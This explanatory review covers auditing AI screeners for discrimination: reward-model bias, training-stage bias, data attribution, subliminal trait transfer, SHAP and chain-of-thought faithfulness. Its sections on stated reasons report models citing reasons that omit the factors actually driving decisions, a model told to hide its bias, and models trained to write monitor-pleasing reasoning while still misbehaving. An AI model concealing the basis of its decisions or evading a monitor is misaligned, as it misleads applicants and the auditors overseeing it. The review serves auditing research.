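*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model of how regulators should treat algorithms. If firms have to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the best policy in the model is to let them use every input that helps prediction, including the protected attribute. Regulators could then detect a firm that departs from the predictions in order to discriminate, so discrimination in the model falls to zero.

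This result assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics perform equally well on average, whichever group they belong to, and that everyone agrees on the outcome to predict. Rambachan and colleagues cite the health tool as a case without that agreement, because the provider cared about cost. Full disclosure would have shown that cost was the label, but people would still have had to argue about whether it was the right one.

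### Who sets the goal for a language model

A company that screens résumés with a general language model has no hiring label to examine. But the ratings people gave the model's answers in post-training are also labels, and they can be biased in the same ways as managers' ratings.

Developers commonly use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how much raters would like an answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer's instructions to the raters therefore shape the goal the model is trained towards, as the choice between cost and illness did in the hospital. For example, raters told to prefer "professional" writing might mark down answers in African American English without any hostility towards the people who speak it.

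Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to favour a particular group's views was not enough to fix this.

An auditor who has access to the reward model can run paired tests on it. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a test that adds a race or gender marker to a response and leaves the rest unchanged. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes one that keeps the response the same and changes the person described in the prompt. In that test, the reward model scored responses about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt said "white" instead of "black", and the gap was about the same for "male" over "female".

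This preference may do less harm than it seems. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. If every answer to a prompt about a white person gets the same bonus, the comparison between those answers doesn't change. But the test also found a smaller preference, of about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, for responses written for that version of the prompt. This smaller preference could affect the comparison, and might teach the model to answer differently depending on whom the prompt describes.

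### Whether tuning removes a bias

When a developer publishes versions of a model from several points in its training, an auditor can measure how much a gap between groups changed at each stage. The gap in the finished model is the gap after pre-training plus the change at each later stage.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured stereotypes in more than 780 saved versions of language models. They compared the probability each version assigned to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply during the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was learning basic language skills. The preference tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words appeared together more often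 in the training text.

Changing the mix of training text had unpredictable effects. When developers left Reddit out of one training set, the model's gender bias fell on both tests that Yahia and colleagues used, but its racial bias rose on one and fell on the other.

Post-training had only modest effects. Stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9% weaker in Llama 3.2, and those about race weakened slightly in all three model families compared. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to intervene during pre-training to remove bias effectively. However, they tested preferences between sentences rather than decisions about people, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

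Post-training can substantially change a model's bias in hiring decisions. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, with one applicant's name and graduation date varied to signal race, sex and age. Before post-training, Gemma 3 called back Black applicants 7.1 percentage points less often than White applicants. Afterwards, the difference was 0.2 points. Granite 4 went from a gap of 6.5 points against Black applicants to 1 point in their favour. Across the other eight models, the average change for race was close to zero.

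Post-training mostly made age bias worse. Callback rates for older applicants fell relative to those for younger applicants in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points on average. Granite 4 lost its bias against Black applicants but went from no age bias to a 10-point bias against older applicants, so a developer that checked only race would have counted its post-training as a success.

The age result may be flawed because the researchers signalled age by changing the graduation date. If the work history stayed the same, older applicants may have looked weaker because they had the same experience despite more years since graduating. That could be a reason to prefer the younger applicant, but it wouldn't explain why the preference was usually stronger after post-training. One explanation is that post-training made the models give more weight to applicants' records in general. Qualifications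 explained 9.3% of the variation in callbacks before post-training and 16.5% after it.

Bone and colleagues also examined versions of Olmo 3 from different points in its post-training. The age bias seemed to come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, rather than from the later training on preferences. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the largest improvement in choosing applicants by their qualifications. The people who wrote or selected the example answers may therefore matter as much as the raters.

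Supervised fine-tuning may also be good at removing bias. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) started with models that leaned towards one demographic group's opinions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning could remove the leaning however strong it was. DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left more of it in place. The stronger the original leaning, the more of the other group's opinions DPO needed to cancel it. These experiments tested opinions, so the results may not hold for decisions about job applicants.

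A model with a callback gap near zero may still have the underlying association. Post-training may have suppressed it only in the situations that the developer trained for, as the dialect results of Hofmann and colleagues suggest. Yahia and colleagues found that post-training left the internal basis of stereotypes largely intact in three small models.

Outsiders usually can't find out who supplied the judgments. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that there is "limited visibility into who is annotating most reward datasets". The public information comes from partial documentation of open datasets, developers' technical reports and general surveys of annotators.

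The stage-by-stage comparisons were possible only because some developers release more than the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes versions of its OLMo models from throughout training. If a developer releases only the final version, an employer can still measure the gap in its screener's decisions but can't tell whether the gap came from the pre-training text, the example answers or the raters.

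## Tracing outputs to training data, and the limits of reading the data

Comparing saved versions of a model can show when a bias appeared during training, but not which examples caused it. Training data attribution aims to identify those examples by estimating how the output would change if a given example were missing from the training data.

The direct way to find out is to delete the example, train the model again and compare the two outputs. To do this for 10,000 past applications, an auditor would have to retrain the résumé screener 10,000 times. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the formula as:

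I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

- z is the training example, and z′ is the output that the auditor wants to explain.
- θ stands for the trained model's parameters.
- L is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts an example.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly.
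- H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvature of the average training loss. For each pair of parameters, it gives the rate at which the slope for one changes as the other moves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts an example's gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move without that example.
- ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up, which gives a single number.

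A positive result means that the loss on z′ would rise without z, so z helped the model produce that output.

For example, suppose a screener gives every applicant the same score, the average of ten past ratings. The average is 6, and one of the ratings is an unfair 1. A new applicant deserves an 8. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the score minus the target, which is 5 for the unfair rating and −2 for the applicant. The curvature is 1, so the influence is −2 × 1 × 5 = −10. Dividing by the ten examples gives −1, the predicted change in the loss if the rating is deleted. Actually deleting it raises the average to 6.56 and lowers the loss from 2 to 1.04, a change of −0.96, which is close to the estimate. The negative sign means that the unfair rating made the screener worse at judging this applicant.

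### What the estimate costs and what it assumes

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it has 64 quintillion entries. Nobody can compute or invert a table that size, so researchers approximate it. The simplest method, GradSim, leaves the Hessian out and compares the two gradients directly. Another, K-FAC, approximates the Hessian using much smaller tables for each layer.

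Even the approximations are slow. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples with influence functions. At that rate, a million examples would take 13 days.

The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss reached a minimum, but developers of large models rarely train for that long. Asking how the model would change without a single example can also be misleading when many examples contain the same pattern. If a thousand performance reviews describe women as less committed, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, even though deleting them all would change a lot.

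### Whether the methods find the right examples

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions identify the data that taught a model something. They chose a feature of English, such as the match between "boy" and "himself", and removed the training sentences that contained it. They trained one model on the full text and another on the remaining text. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the first model had probably learned to answer those from the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

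The share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for "himself" and "herself" and at most 35% for facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. A keyword search found the right sentences for "himself" and "herself" every time, though it did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three grammar tests.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But when a model trained on Wikipedia was tested on facts, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. An auditor who wants to know why a screener favors male engineers might likewise get sentences about men and sentences about engineers, but few that connect the two. The researchers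 used small models and trained each only once, so the rates could be different for current systems.

Different attribution methods also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity as measured by a separate model, and shared words. The study tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher, a test on which guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between the methods based on shared words and those based on text similarity.

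The study shows that the choice of family matters, but not which family is right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A vendor accused of training on biased reviews could do this, so an auditor should choose a method before seeing the results.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, and how each example influenced one particular model. The two differ because examples used late in training have more influence on the model.

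When an auditor traces a single output, the highest scores often go to training examples with similar wording. Kowal and colleagues instead score examples by how much they strengthen a pattern in the model's activations that represents a whole concept, such as malice. They tested this method on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as those giving bad medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the model's malice. A much simpler filter, which only measures how strongly each example activates the pattern, often worked about as well as influence functions and took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples.

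All of these methods need a lot of access. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what an outsider can do without the model's parameters. If the outsider has the full training data and knows the general type of model, a stand-in model trained on the same data can give scores similar to the real model's. If the type is unknown, the stand-in fails, even if the outsider can query the real model as often as needed. An employer that rents a general language model usually doesn't have the training data.

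### Tracing a demographic bias

Researchers have traced a demographic bias to individual documents in word embeddings, a simpler kind of model that represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. These lists pick up gender stereotypes. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet and colleagues (2018) estimated how removing a small part of the training text would change a measure of this bias. They could then rank documents by their effect and find those whose removal would reduce the bias most. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) describes the agreement between these estimates and the actual effect of removing the text as remarkable, and uses the same approach to reduce bias.

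A bias test usually measures something other than what the model was trained to do. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) deals with this by taking the training example's gradient from the training loss and allowing the other gradient in the formula to come from a different measure, such as a bias score.

An auditor could in principle apply the same idea to a paired test. The score would be the difference between the screener's answers to the man's and the woman's versions of a résumé, and the auditor would look for training examples that widen it. Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar contrast between a correct and an incorrect sentence, which was essential for two of their four grammar tests. But they tested grammar and facts, and Kowal and colleagues tested traits such as malice and flattery. Success with word embeddings is weak evidence that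 attribution would explain a large language model's hiring decision, because the relevant examples may be spread over pre-training and several later stages.

### Why the data do not give a forecast

Attribution works backwards from a finished model. Biderman and colleagues argue that no theory yet lets an auditor predict how a model will treat people by reading its training data. Developers can forecast a model's overall loss fairly well from its size and computing budget, but not its biases.

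Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession in the same proportion as in US labour statistics. They report that matching those proportions in the training images is not enough, and that no current training method achieves the target.

One reason is that models can exaggerate an imbalance in their data. In image classifiers, this happens mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than what the model is supposed to predict. Later stages of training can strengthen or weaken the bias. Models that start from different random parameters can also end up behaving differently.

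Some engineers reply that they don't need a theory, because they can train a model, test it and fix what goes wrong. Biderman and colleagues agree that this approach has been very successful, but argue that the fixes often leave the cause in place. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before.

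An auditor can test a finished screener directly, so the lack of a theory for predicting a model's behavior from its training data is a bigger problem for people who have only the data to judge. A provider could examine its data for bias, as Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires, and still be unable to say how the trained model will behave. This may improve, since researchers have begun to use smaller models to forecast some properties of larger ones, including social bias.

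### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Forecasting is harder still when another model wrote the data. Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They may do this to make a cheaper version of the teacher or to pass on a skill. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, April 2026) that the student can also acquire traits that have nothing to do with the content of those outputs. They call this subliminal learning.

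In their main experiment, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano with an instruction to love owls. The researchers asked it to continue lists of numbers, threw out answers that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these answers and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 ways. It named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction did not have this effect.

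More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a GPT-4.1 teacher to write insecure computer code, and such training is known to make a model endorse harmful behaviour in general. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to harmless questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. When the teacher wrote out correct solutions to school maths problems instead of numbers, the rate was about 8%.

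The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to share a base model, meaning they started from the same parameters. Numbers generated by one model did not reliably affect a different one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, but they reportedly have the same starting point.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose giving the teacher a trait moves its parameters by a small amount Δ. This changes its answers to unrelated questions by JΔ, where J is a table of how those answers respond to each parameter. If the loss is the squared error, a student that starts from the same parameters and takes one small training step to match the answers moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this direction by Δ, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives |JΔ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly towards the teacher's trait,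 unless the trait had no effect on the answers. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the argument fails.

The signal does not seem to be a readable message. Neither people nor language models could reliably find the trait in the filtered data, and the preference did not appear when the researchers put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the parameters shared by the teacher and student, which made the effect 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. This suggests that accidental quirks of the parameters carry the signal, because noise should have weakened the effect if it depended on meaningful links, such as one between cats and the number nine.

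Number lists are an unusual kind of training data, so *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary sentences. The researchers told a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to love an animal and had it paraphrase sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The table shows how much more often students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose the animal than students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite.

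| Animal | Sentences on other subjects | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

Student models trained on paraphrases of the hostile sentences, one of which called dolphins "vicious bullies", still developed a stronger preference for dolphins. The effect was weak or absent for three of the five animals, and nobody knows why. Gisler and colleagues tested only one model, and no human systematically checked the paraphrases.

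*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that social biases can pass to a model through text with no explicit demographic references. Counting how often a dataset mentions each group would therefore not rule out this kind of bias.

### Detecting a hidden signal

A signal that is invisible in any single example may still show up in the average of thousands. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied datasets of short answers that Draganov and colleagues had created. These datasets had passed hidden preferences, on topics including Catholicism, New York City and Stalin, between different families of models, even after filters removed every explicit mention. A shared base model is therefore not always necessary for this kind of transfer.

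Jürß and Liò used a standard program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same question, averaged the differences over the dataset, and found the 20 terms closest to that average in a list of several hundred. They counted a topic as detected if at least one of the 20 terms was related to it.

With a clean version of the teacher for comparison, the method detected the hidden topic in 97% of cases, with false alarms in 7%. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the teacher model was unknown and the comparison used other models, the method detected the topic in 57% of cases, with false alarms in 11%, and the correlation fell to 0.46.

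This is a good result for a method that needs so few resources, but the test was easier than a real audit because every example in a dataset came from the biased teacher and each dataset had only one hidden topic. The method also can't distinguish support from hostility. It might reveal that a dataset relates to Muslims, for instance, without showing whether a model trained on it would favour or penalise them.

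Hadley and Gultepe also used gradients to look for traces of the teachers' bias. They gave some teachers a written instruction and steered others, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's activations. They then calculated the average gradient that the teachers' number lists would produce in an unbiased model. For steered teachers, this gradient pointed partly in the direction of the added vector, clearly in one model and more weakly in the other. For teachers with a written instruction, they found nothing. They also examined the model's activations while it processed the lists, and found nothing for either kind of teacher. Hadley and Gultepe add that they would probably have missed even the successful cases if they hadn't already known which vectors to look for.

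Since inspection is unreliable, Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where models and training data come from. If a vendor fine-tuned the résumé screener on example decisions written by another model, the auditor would want to know which model wrote them and whether it shares a base model with the screener. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that generated the data. The auditor could run paired tests on that model, which might reveal a bias even if the examples it wrote look harmless.

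This works only if the vendor kept the records and the older model is still available. A model can also behave well in tests but differently elsewhere, so Cloud and colleagues think safety evaluations should examine a model's internal mechanisms and origins.

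## The reasons a model gives for its decisions

An auditor who can't trace a rejection to the training data can look at the reasons given for it. A résumé screener built on a language model might write that the applicant lacks management experience. This is a justification, an argument that the decision was right. If the screener instead scores applicants from columns of data, software can calculate feature-importance scores, which measure how much each column raised or lowered an applicant's score.

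The reasons a model gives for a decision are distinct from the computation that produced it. For example, a résumé screener might give lack of management experience as its reason for rejecting a woman. She may really lack that experience, but the screener might have accepted a man who lacked it too.

### What a feature-importance score measures

The most widely used method for calculating these scores, SHAP, relies on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, write it as:

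φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here i is the input being measured, n is the number of inputs, and S is any set of the other inputs, including the empty set. The term f(S) is the model's average output for people who match this applicant on the inputs in S. The result is the average change in that output when input i is added, across all possible orders of adding the inputs.

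Suppose a screener uses two inputs, an applicant's postcode and whether they hold a certain certificate, and its average score is 50. Applicants from Eastside average 40, applicants with the certificate average 60, and applicants with both average 45. Adding the Eastside postcode lowers the average by 10 if it comes first and by 15 if it comes after the certificate, so its value is the average of the two, −12.5. The certificate's value, calculated the same way, is +7.5. The two values add up to −5, the difference between the score of an Eastside applicant with the certificate and the overall average.

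The score shows that the postcode mattered but not why. For example, two companies might each get half their applicants from Eastside, where 80% of applicants are Black and the rest White, and half from Westside, where the shares are reversed. Recruiters at Company A favour White applicants, while those at Company B avoid people with long commutes.

| Share invited to interview | Black, Eastside | White, Eastside | Black, Westside | White, Westside |
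|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Company B | 44% | 44% | 56% | 56% |

Both companies invited 44% of applicants from Eastside and 56% from Westside. A screener whose only input is the postcode would learn the same rule from either company's records, and SHAP would give an Eastside postcode a score of −6 in both cases. To find out whether postcode stands in for race, the auditor needs to know the applicants' race and compare people of the same race across postcodes.

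*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link to a group. Postcode meets that definition at Company A but not at Company B. Company B's rule also passes fewer Black applicants, however, which raises the question of disparate impact. Many real inputs probably predict the outcome partly through their link to a group and partly in other ways.

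If the screener receives both race and postcode, SHAP divides the credit between them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that this can mislead people about the source of the discrimination. The division may also change when the model is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can do all three of the following: reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. If two inputs are interchangeable, retraining with a different random seed reverses their order about half the time. Averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models stabilises the ranking, but interchangeable inputs then tie.

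A company can also make a protected attribute look unimportant without changing the model. In one case from US census data, Hwang and colleagues found that age was the most important input when recorded in years, but only the fifth most important when grouped into 12 ranges. Putting White people in the same category as Black or Asian people could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how even a moderately complex model behaves. They note that running the model many times can work better, once the auditor has defined the question precisely. An auditor checking for discrimination would usually do this with a paired test.

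Even an accurate importance score is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the input stands for. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to judge whether borrowers would repay small loans on time, with advice from a model deliberately biased against women. For some people, the model used gender, and for others it used the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Importance scores helped people notice the unfairness when the input was gender, but not when it was university. In both versions, people who saw the scores approved fewer women. In the university version, people who saw the scores made fairer decisions after the researchers told them about the bias.

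### When a stated reason is faithful

A stated reason is faithful if it reports what influenced the decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, say that each step of the reasoning must affect the answer and that the reasoning must include every factor that mattered. The reasoning doesn't have to describe every calculation. A faithful reason can still be discriminatory, as when a screening model rejects a woman because of her sex and gives that as the reason.

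In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example multiple-choice questions whose correct answers always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for a new question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They never mentioned the pattern in their explanations and instead justified the wrong answers in detail. In another test, Turpin and colleagues described two people in an ambiguous situation and added weak evidence about each, which the models could use to justify a choice based on a stereotype.

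In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from hiring. They asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

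To measure faithfulness, Matton and colleagues compare how much each fact in a question affects the model's answers with how often the explanations cite that fact. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which was incompetent. These are the results for GPT-4o, where an effect of 0 means that changing the fact left the answers as they were:

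| Fact | Effect on answers | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% |

The faithfulness score was −0.34, with a wide margin of error. GPT-4o almost always answered that nobody could tell, and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the men's incomes from the question, it often named the man asking for help, so the ambiguity can't have been the whole reason. They suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity. The reason missing from its explanation was therefore probably a safeguard against prejudice.

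Researchers have since tested newer models by planting a hint about the answer in the question. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The rate depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle test in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. These rates are also a poor guide to résumé screening, because a résumé doesn't usually come with a hint about the right decision.

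### Searching for biases that the model does not cite

Arcuschin and colleagues tested realistic decisions instead, and automated the search for factors that affect them without appearing among the model's reasons. They call such a factor an unverbalized bias. A factor qualifies if it flips decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other, by McNemar's test, and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing the fact as irrelevant does.

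The search has five steps:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and gives three from each group to a language model, which suggests factors that might sway a decision. This model never sees the decisions themselves.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application for each factor, and a third checks a sample of the pairs for unrelated differences. This check removed 42% of the factors. Résumé length failed, for instance, because the longer résumés also listed more achievements.
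3. The program collects the tested model's decisions on the original applications and drops any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of them.
4. It sends the pairs in stages, starting with about 200 and doubling the number each time. After each stage it drops factors that the model cites too often in flipped cases, and those with almost no chance of reaching significance.
5. It reports the factors that pass McNemar's test. The threshold is stricter when there are more factors to test, and strictest in the early stages, which avoids the false alarms that repeated checking would otherwise cause.

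The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on three tasks: inviting applicants to interview for a software job, approving loans and admitting students to university. The résumés came from Karvonen and Marks, who had already found neutral-sounding reasons behind biased hiring decisions. The search found 52 unverbalized biases, with effects of between 1.5 and 6 percentage points and an average of 3.4. These are six of them:

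| Task | Model | What the model favoured | Effect (points) | How often it cited this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minority | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
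| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

In the religion test, the two versions of an application could differ by just one sentence about the applicant's faith. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected one version, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the other, although the ratio was the same.

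Another pair concerned a 55-year-old janitor who gave his income as $156,564. The same model flagged this income as suspiciously high for a janitor and a sign of possible fraud when the application called him Caucasian, but approved the loan and cited his "strong income level" when it called him African American. Either response would have seemed plausible on its own. A single pair proves little, but across 1,490 applications the imbalance was far too large to be chance.

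All 46 biases that involved gender, race or religion favoured women or minorities, which fits most recent audits that changed only names. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that post-training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence. They also tested only one type of job, so the models might favour men for other jobs.

The researchers calculated the effects' 95% confidence intervals with a method meant for two separate groups, which ignores the extra precision of paired tests. About a third of the intervals include zero, but this casts less doubt on those effects than it seems to.

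The search can miss biases because it tests only the factors that a language model suggests. To check how well it finds biases among those factors, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and to hide this in its reasoning. The search found 34 of 40 hidden biases. When they told the model to state its preference openly, the search correctly excluded all 40 biases because they were no longer hidden.

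### What written reasoning does reveal

Models cited most of the factors that the researchers tested. The study covered 1,926 combinations of a model, a task and a factor, excluding those with Grok 4.1 Fast. The search dropped 81% of these because the model cited the factor too often, found no significant effect in 17%, and found an unverbalized bias in the remaining 49. The search usually dropped a cited factor before establishing whether it affected decisions, so the 81% is not the share of biases that the reasoning revealed.

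Some of the cited factors had much larger effects than any of the unverbalized ones. In one test, living near the job raised an applicant's chance of an interview by 20 percentage points, and the model cited location in every case where the decision changed. In another, better English raised the chance by 21.5 points, and the model cited language in 79% of cases. An auditor who read the reasoning would have noticed both factors. A preference for better English could disadvantage people because of their national origin.

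Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for monitoring, which requires only some sign of a problem. They also note that reasoning is more likely to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it. A model screening résumés can answer yes or no without writing anything first, so its reasoning lacks that advantage.

### What an auditor can conclude

If the screener's reasoning mentions an applicant's race, the auditor knows that the model detected it, even if the résumé never states it. The mention doesn't show whether race affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast cited race in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It inferred from one applicant's name that she probably belonged to an underrepresented minority, and wrote that this "adds diversity value". In a loan decision, it noted the applicant's background but called it irrelevant.

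The admissions comment is a stronger lead than the loan comment, but the auditor would need paired tests to confirm either. For Grok, the search dropped race before measuring its effect on admissions, so the results don't show whether race affected Grok's decisions more or less than GPT-4.1's.

Reasoning that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race had no effect. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) analysed more than 27,000 chains of thought and found that biased answers often came without any openly biased statement about gender. It also found that more logical reasoning did not necessarily mean less bias.

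An omission from a model's explanation also does not show that the model concealed anything. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of its computation worked like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size, but when asked, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It had no apparent motive to hide how it adds. A model may just write the explanation that usually accompanies such an answer.

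However, the experiment with Gemma shows that concealment is possible, so an auditor who finds an unmentioned bias should ask for the employer's instruction to the screener.

The auditor should also ask whether the developer trained the model to include or avoid certain content in its reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that when developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, the models learned to write such reasoning but kept misbehaving. Similarly, training a screening model never to mention race could remove the mentions without removing race's effect on its decisions, so the auditor would need to repeat the paired tests after such training.

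## Protected attributes inside the model

A résumé screener's written reasoning may leave out an applicant's sex even when sex changed the decision. An auditor with white-box access can look in the screener's activations instead. Researchers who do this often conclude that a model "encodes" race or sex, but that can mean four different things, each harder to show than the one before:

1. A researcher can predict the attribute from the activations.
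2. The model represents the attribute itself, and not just other facts that tend to go with it.
3. The decision changes when a researcher alters that representation.
4. The decision depends on that representation in ordinary use, when nobody interferes.

The screener could meet any of these conditions without meeting the next. Its activations might reflect each applicant's occupation but not sex. An auditor could still use them to guess that most of the nurses are women. Or the model might represent sex but use it only to choose between "he" and "she" in a summary. If a researcher made that representation much stronger, the model might reject applicants it would never otherwise reject.

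### Predicting an attribute from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict an attribute from a model's activations, without changing the model. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The researcher fits w and b on data from some people and tests the probe on data from others. If the inputs contain names, the test should use names that weren't in the training data, because otherwise the probe may have memorised which names belong to which group.

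Probes can find attributes that people don't expect the data to contain. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, studied 1.3 million images of stained tissue from 257,322 patients of a New York health system. An existing image model converted each small piece of tissue into 384 numbers. The researchers trained a second network, more flexible than a simple probe, to predict the patient's sex, age group and self-reported race from those numbers.

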